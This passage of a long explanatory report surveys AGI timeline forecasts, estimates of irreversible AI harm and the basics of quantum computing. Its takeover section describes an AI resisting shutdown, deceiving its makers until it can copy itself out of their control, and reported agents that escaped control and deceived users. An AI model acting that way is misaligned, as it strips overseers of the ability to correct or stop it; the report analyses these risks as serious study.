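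80,000 Hours thinks the harder Metaculus question is a poor test of AGI. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system might do every office job and still fail the robotics requirement. But none of the tests requires the AI to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

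### Models based on computing power

Several forecasters have tried to calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The oldest method compares computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted that machines would match people in 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra used a version of this method in 2020. She estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-sized system, allowed for improvements in algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

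Tom Davidson then added the effect of AI on AI research and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. With newer figures, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

That paper also uses a much simpler method, extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies. In late 2025 their combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier industry that grew so quickly eventually slowed, so the project gives this method only a little weight.

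### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, based its own model on trends in what AI can do. The model simulates progress in three stages.

**Coding.** The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The model begins with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is:

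Time needed = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon today)

Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, at 80% success. The horizon in April 2026 was an hour and a half, so it would have to double about 10.4 times. If each doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder arrives in autumn 2029. If it needs a horizon of three working years and each doubling takes five and a half months, it arrives in autumn 2031. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and it is possible that no finite horizon is enough.

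The project's model adjusts this simple trend for the possibility that growth in computing power slows, which would delay the date, and that AI speeds up its own development, which would bring it forward. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach.

**Research taste.** In the second stage, AI's taste in experiments improves until a "Superhuman AI Researcher" makes all human researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends largely on how good that taste already is when coding is automated, and on how much a shortage of chips limits experiments.

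In the third stage, self-improvement, AI does all the research, and progress accelerates only if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Some simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stops accelerating until companies get more chips. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of getting there in under three years.

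The modellers run many simulations with different assumptions, which gives a probability distribution for each milestone. Some of the assumptions are based on data and the rest are guesses, so each modeller also adjusts the result by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found.

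### A year of revisions

The project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model behind AI 2027, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Over the next eleven months, they moved their forecast earlier by more than they had delayed it.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
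|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its measurements, and new models from three companies had kept up the fast recent trend. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. The worked example above uses these two pairs of guesses, which alone move the simple calculation by two years.

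By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred a method that did not depend on guessing a horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses how much AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

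The starting point, how much AI speeds up programmers today, is very uncertain. A METR study found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those figures were too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's staff survey, the average was 4 times. Using 1.2 in the calculation moves the date to May 2029 and using 4 moves it to September 2027, a difference of less than two years. Changing the doubling time from five months to ten would delay the date by almost as much.

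The authors also tried a version based on revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This somewhat reassured them, but they still gave wide ranges. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues were surprised by the 1.7-fold effect of AI they inferred from it. In their August model, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three.

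All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support the new date. One continues the recent improvement in AI's research taste and gives July or September 2027. Another uses a graph from Anthropic of how many research tasks AI can do with little or no help, and gives late 2027. A third extends the speed-up that Anthropic's staff say they get from AI, and gives mid-2028. These extrapolations are less independent than they look because they all rely heavily on information from or about one company.

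The authors also took their old model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Those simulations had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required the effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution would then have been growing more slowly than in most of the matching simulations.

A model that gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens may be wrong. Discarding the simulations that do not fit corrects some of its assumptions, but any other faults remain. The authors looked for the cause of their error and reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates also depend on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the true share were 44%, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, the effect of AI would fall from 1.7 to about 1.4, and the old model's error would be smaller.

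### Other forecasts since METR's report

Some people who accept METR's findings think the new dates are too early. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that many people are now making changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting rapid internal progress.

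The researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower course. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

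The two men agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that even a 20% chance would justify serious preparation. Erdil's date for full automation is also early, ten years before the median date that LEAP's expert panel gave for AGI, a milestone that covers only non-physical work.

Others have moved closer to Kokotajlo. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he says, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He thinks the methods that brought rapid progress in mathematics will soon work for AI research too. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow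 the government could exist within a year. This estimate is about what AI might be able to do, and Christiano has a separate figure for the chance of an actual takeover.

### What economists expect

Economists have mostly forecast the effects of AI rather than its arrival. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. In every group, the median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are 2% or less, but at that rate the economy would still take 28 years to double.

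The forecasters allowed for further improvement in AI. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. It writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

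Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth was 3.5%, far below the usual 30% threshold for transformative AI. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. These would be large changes, but growth was about as fast after the Second World War.

An economist can therefore expect AI close to AGI by 2030 and still not expect transformative AI. Respondents cited the decades earlier technologies took to spread, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and likely government responses. Karger and colleagues found that long-run disagreement came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from views of how quickly AI would improve.

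Some economic theory allows for far larger effects if AI restarts the feedback between output and ideas. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can replace most human labour. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in the same year that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His estimate covers the near-term use of AI that helps with a limited set of tasks, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other.

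### What interest rates imply

Interest rates on long-term bonds give some indication of whether investors expect transformative AI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect it have less reason to save, because it could make them so rich that they would hardly need the extra money, or kill them before they could spend it. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates, so low rates suggest that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

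A bond that will pay $100 in 30 years, after inflation, costs about $48 today if it yields 2.5% a year. If investors come to believe there is a 50% chance that the money will be worth almost nothing to them by then, they will pay only half as much, which raises the yield to 4.9%. If they put the chance at 10%, the price falls to $43 and the yield rises to only 2.9%.

So interest rates might reveal a widespread belief that transformative AI is likely within 30 years, but they are a poor way to detect a belief that it has a 10% chance, because yields often move by 0.4 percentage points for other reasons. The yield on American 30-year inflation-protected bonds rose from below zero in late 2021 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. Central banks and heavy government borrowing are more ordinary explanations for that rise than AI, which could account for all of it only if investors thought transformative AI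 more likely than not. Nobody can observe what the yield would have been without AI.

Some savers may also do the opposite of what the theory predicts. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI, while prices and rents stay high, has more reason to save. If enough people saved more, interest rates would fall as transformative AI approached. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is not near, and they do not show that investors have considered the question carefully.

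### What the public expects

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do, but the difference is small for the next few months and large after that. In LEAP's spring survey, the public expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, while experts expected 3.4 hours. For a horizon of eight hours, the public's median date was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

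Going from three hours to eight takes only about one and a half doublings, so the public's answers imply that the horizon will double roughly every seven years after 2026, and the experts' answers imply every two to three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated the actual doubling time at about four months. Both groups may have expected a sudden slowdown, but it seems more likely that many people gave the two dates without working out the pace they implied. That would also make their dates for AGI less reliable.

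The public also expects AI to matter less. Its average forecast for 2040 was 7.25 on Silver's scale, much closer to credit cards than to electricity. That average had risen by only 0.07 in nine months, while the superforecasters' had risen by 0.39.

### Why the dates differ

The main forecasts refer to several milestones, and most predate the results of autumn 2026.

| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
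|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of jobs | Median 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, if before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
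| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but not the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts. The safety leaders' milestone includes most physical jobs, which should make their date later. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since AI must beat top professionals in every office occupation and most of the panel must agree that it has. But a panel that expected AI to take over 90% of all jobs by 2033 would be unlikely to expect it to need another 17 years to master the remaining office work.

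The two surveys were also less than three months apart, so new evidence cannot explain much of the difference. The choice of respondents probably explains most of it. Safety leaders have usually spent years thinking about AGI, but many chose that career because they already expected it soon. LEAP's experts are a broader group, and some may never have tried to forecast AGI.

The date of a survey matters more when opinion is moving quickly. On Metaculus, the median date shifted earlier by about three years between February and July 2026, before the autumn's results. LEAP's experts might well give earlier dates if asked again today. But the November forecasts probably exaggerate the shift among experts as a whole, because people who publish a new forecast within weeks of a report are more likely to be those whose minds it changed.

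## How likely is an AI-driven change that cannot be undone?

Predicting when AGI will arrive does not show whether it would do permanent harm, and experts disagree about the harm even more than about the date. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

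People who worry about permanent harm from AI usually have one of three routes in mind. AI systems with harmful goals might seize power. A person, group or state might use obedient AI to hold power indefinitely. Or humans might gradually lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

News reports tend to focus on the weapons AI might use. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), for example, mentions an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. It is harder to explain why AI would attack people at all, and why nobody would stop it. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that this will happen into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

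| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that never seeks power against its makers' wishes is much harder to build than AI that merely looks safe enough to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
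| Their power grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost control | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Someone who is sure of the first two premises would get about 10% from the original figures, and someone who also doubled the two 40% estimates would get about 40%. Reasonable people can therefore reach very different totals without disagreeing greatly about any one step.

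The fourth premise relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. An AI could achieve almost any long-term goal more easily with more money and computing power, and could not pursue it after being switched off. It could therefore resist its makers without hating them. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would change minds, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

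In Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed that people would always be able to turn a dangerous AI off. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. Safety researchers usually answer that a capable AI would behave well until it had copied itself to computers its makers did not control. To do that, it would have to deceive people for a long time without making a serious mistake. According to Common Dreams, AI agents have already escaped human control, hacked outside computers and deceived users. These incidents make the fourth premise more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for the fifth, because people found out and could respond.

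Rivalry between AI systems is another obstacle to takeover. If several companies and countries have equally strong AI, a system that rebels must defeat the others as well as its makers. But this protects people only if the other systems are loyal. Companies use similar training methods, so the same fault could appear in all the systems, and they might find it easier to bargain with each other than to fight. Rivalry can also help an attacker, as rivalry between Indigenous peoples helped Cortés in Mexico. A balance of power also lasts only while the rivals remain similarly strong. If AI research accelerates sharply, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close. Takeover is therefore the route whose likelihood depends most on how sudden the change is.

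### Lock-in by people who control AI

AI that does exactly what its owners want could also cause permanent harm. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that software can store a detailed description of someone's values and copy it exactly, and that AI systems could enforce those values without dying, tiring or changing their minds. They think an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

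Keeping several copies of information and regularly correcting errors in them can make its loss much less likely. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of its founding values in different places, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year, a computer compares them and restores any that differ from the majority. The values are lost only if at least six copies become corrupted in the same year. If the corruptions are independent, the chance of that in any given year is about one in two billion. A single copy would have an even chance of becoming corrupted within 69 years.

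Preserving the values is easier than preserving the regime. Every empire and dictatorship so far has either fallen or changed greatly. If a regime has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each year, then:

Chance of lasting T years = (1 − h)^T

If the regime's annual chance of ending, *h*, is 1%, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union survived. *h* must fall to about 0.07% for the regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

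AI could remove some of the usual causes of a regime's collapse, such as a dictator's death, a quarrel among heirs, or soldiers who sometimes refuse to shoot. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within a day. An AI police force would not change sides out of sympathy, so past regimes are a poor guide to the internal stability of one that needs no human staff. Foreign rivals would still be a danger, and history is more informative about that. A state that can never revise its aims may even adapt more slowly than its competitors. Lock-in on the scale that Finnveden and colleagues describe therefore depends mainly on most of the world's powers combining, as they stipulate, or on one power defeating the rest.

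Holden Karnofsky believes this could be the most important century in history, but he regards lock-in as a weak point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". His doubts concern societies that stay the same for billions of years, but a regime that lasted only a few centuries would still be irreversible for everyone alive when it began.

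Experts have forecast a milder version of this danger. In the ninth survey of the expert panel LEAP (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change overall. If AI progress is rapid, however, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them. This is not a forecast of lock-in, because countries can recover from authoritarian rule, as Spain and Chile did, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress to help rulers who want to escape control by voters.

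### Gradual disempowerment

The third route needs neither a hostile AI nor a dictator. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately by voting, shopping and striking, and because these systems depend on human work and would break down if they neglected people's needs for long. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and most households get their money from work.

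If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose both economic and political influence, even if nobody intends it. Workers lose wages, and strikes no longer stop production. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't. The more automated companies can then spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour more automation.

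Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on benefits or investments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom, which is another reason not to rely on growth figures as a warning.

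The loss would be hard to reverse because people would need the powers they had lost in order to regain them. A general strike cannot restore workers' influence if nobody depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Societies may adapt, however. The changes would take years and happen in public, and voters could demand higher taxes on AI companies, public ownership of shares or a legal right to human decisions. Industrial countries introduced pensions, labour laws and wider voting rights, but they did so when factories needed workers and armies needed conscripts, which gave ordinary people bargaining power.

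Oil states offer a partial test. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens, and many such governments are authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic, but it already had strong institutions when companies found large oil reserves there in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that rules for sharing AI's profits would be much easier to pass before most people lose their jobs. However, Norway still needs people to run its courts, police and hospitals, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

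Their argument also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause, caused for example by a chip shortage or political backlash, would give institutions time to catch up. Gradual disempowerment therefore offers more chances to change course than a takeover would, but fewer clear signs of when to do so.

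### Is it already too late?

In June 2025 Sam Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the metaphor, taken literally, means that the point of no return has passed.

The rest of the essay is milder. Altman describes a fast but manageable change in which astonishing things soon become routine. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world in 2027. He also wanted developers to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country had too much control over it. This advice only makes sense if people can still affect the outcome. Altman says AI development has started something people will not stop, but he doesn't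 say that a good future is out of reach.

The two are easy to confuse. Nobody could uninvent printing after the fifteenth century, but people could still decide what to print.

Even some very pessimistic writers don't think the point of no return has passed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for governments to agree not to build superintelligent AI. Governments also still have power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop the company from developing better ones, so it is weaker evidence of that power than a real pause would be.

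The strongest argument that it is too late is that AI may advance faster than remedies can be developed. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately. If those tools take three years to build and AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, they will come too late unless a stopgap, such as an emergency limit on the largest training runs, works in the meantime.

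### What surveys and tournaments found

The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked different respondents different versions of a question about extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. It was also 5% when the question specified the next 100 years. When the question referred only to disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

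That last answer is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Describing a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

Critics also think the survey encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited replied. These are reasons not to treat 5% as the settled opinion of the field, though they don't prove that the true median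 is lower.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Their arguments hardly narrowed the gap, so it is unlikely that the two groups disagreed mainly because they did not know each other's reasons.

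LEAP's ninth survey collected forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The forecasts were conditional on how quickly AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
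|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke effective laws first. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%.

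A catastrophe of the kind LEAP described might not be irreversible. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in about five years, but the population eventually recovered. Permanent disempowerment, however, might kill nobody. LEAP's figures are therefore evidence of how dangerous AI is, but only indirect evidence of how likely people are to lose control permanently.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

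In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a post that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post brought the subject to a much larger audience, with more than 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Could" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty, but several researchers soon gave more definite views.

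Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said present models pose a low risk but future AI could kill everyone. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher, apparently Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high".

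Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, went further on 23 October and put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He said the outcome "depends on what we do next" and proposed slowing the largest training runs.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", without giving a number. This is closer to a forecast of a point of no return than the other forecasts are, because people could permanently lose control and still survive.

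These researchers know the technology well, and some risk their careers by criticising the industry. But people who speak out after a colleague's warning are not a random sample. Researchers who put the risk at 0.1% had much less reason to post about it, and journalists had less reason to quote them.

Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this policy preference how high they think the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at only 2% may still want a slowdown, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

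### What researchers mention unprompted

AI researchers seem much less preoccupied with extinction when nobody brings it up. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them for their single biggest worry. Ananya Karanam, one of the team, sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
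| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The figures support this, although 3.4% understates interest in permanent change. The answers about control, concentrated power and disempowerment could each refer to one of the three routes, and together with existential risk they make up as much as 12%.

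The survey does not contradict the 5% median from 2023, because its open question measures what is on researchers' minds and does not estimate how likely a disaster is. Someone might think AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already here and they can do something about it.

### What the public thinks

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles, and 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in another American poll, taken after the warnings of September 2026, saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

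These answers probably overstate how likely people think it is that AI will destroy humanity. In LEAP's survey, the public gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Anyone who thought AI would probably destroy humanity in the next few decades would have to give a higher figure. Some may have had a later date in mind, but many people probably say "somewhat likely" when they mean that something is worth worrying about.

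*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. People who already want controls are more likely to support them while they can still prevent an irreversible change.

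### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

It would be convenient to combine all these estimates into one probability, but they refer to different events over different periods.

| Group or person | Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
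| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% |
| Turner | October 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 33% |

Converting a ten-year figure into one for 2100 requires knowing how the risk changes over time. If Turner thought the risk would stay the same in every decade, a one in three chance per decade would imply a 95% chance of extinction by 2100. If he thought almost all the danger lay in the next few years, his figure for 2100 would be barely above 33%.

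Conditional forecasts cause a similar problem. The 10% from LEAP's experts applies only if AI progress is rapid. Someone who accepted their figures, thought rapid and slow progress equally likely, and ignored the cases in between would get an overall probability of 6%.

Even when people answer the same question, the result depends on how their answers are averaged. If five forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5%, the mean is 23%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 6%. The answers of the 59 safety leaders could be reported as 25% (the median) or 34% (the mean).

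Adding more forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. Many safety researchers have read the same books and work with one another, so ten similar estimates from them may contain little more information than two or three. Some survey answers may contain hardly any information. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a real probability in mind, and thinks they give a number only because someone asks.

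An average can also hide what people disagree about. Field found that the experts fell into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to act on drives of its own. If the camps were equal in size, and the first put the risk at 1% and the second at 40%, the average would be about 20%, which neither camp believes. To find out which camp is right, a government would learn more by testing whether advanced AI systems resist being switched off than by asking more people for estimates.

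## What could quantum computers change?

Quantum computers could change civilisation only by solving particular problems that ordinary computers cannot, such as breaking encryption or predicting how a new material will behave. They have no goals and cannot replace workers or soldiers, so the ways AI might do permanent harm do not apply to them. Their importance depends on which problems only they can solve, and on whether engineers can build machines that make few enough errors to solve them.

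### Qubits and interference

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single charged atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a number called an amplitude. Squaring the amplitude gives the probability of seeing that value when someone measures the qubit. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out.

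One common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a 0 into an equal combination in which 0 and 1 both have an amplitude of √½. It turns a 1 into the same combination, except that the amplitude of 1 is −√½. If a qubit starts at 0 and goes through the gate twice without anyone measuring it in between, the amplitudes are:

Amplitude of 1 = √½ × √½ + √½ × (−√½) = 0

Amplitude of 0 = √½ × √½ + √½ × √½ = 1

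The qubit is certain to be 0 again because its amplitudes cancel and reinforce one another, an effect called interference. A coin, by contrast, is just as random after two flips as after one.

Forty qubits have about a trillion possible combinations of 0s and 1s, each with its own amplitude, but a measurement gives only one combination, at random. A machine that simply put a trillion answers into superposition would return the right one with a chance of one in a trillion, no better than guessing. It is therefore misleading to say, as people often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this only for some problems.

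### Which calculations become faster?

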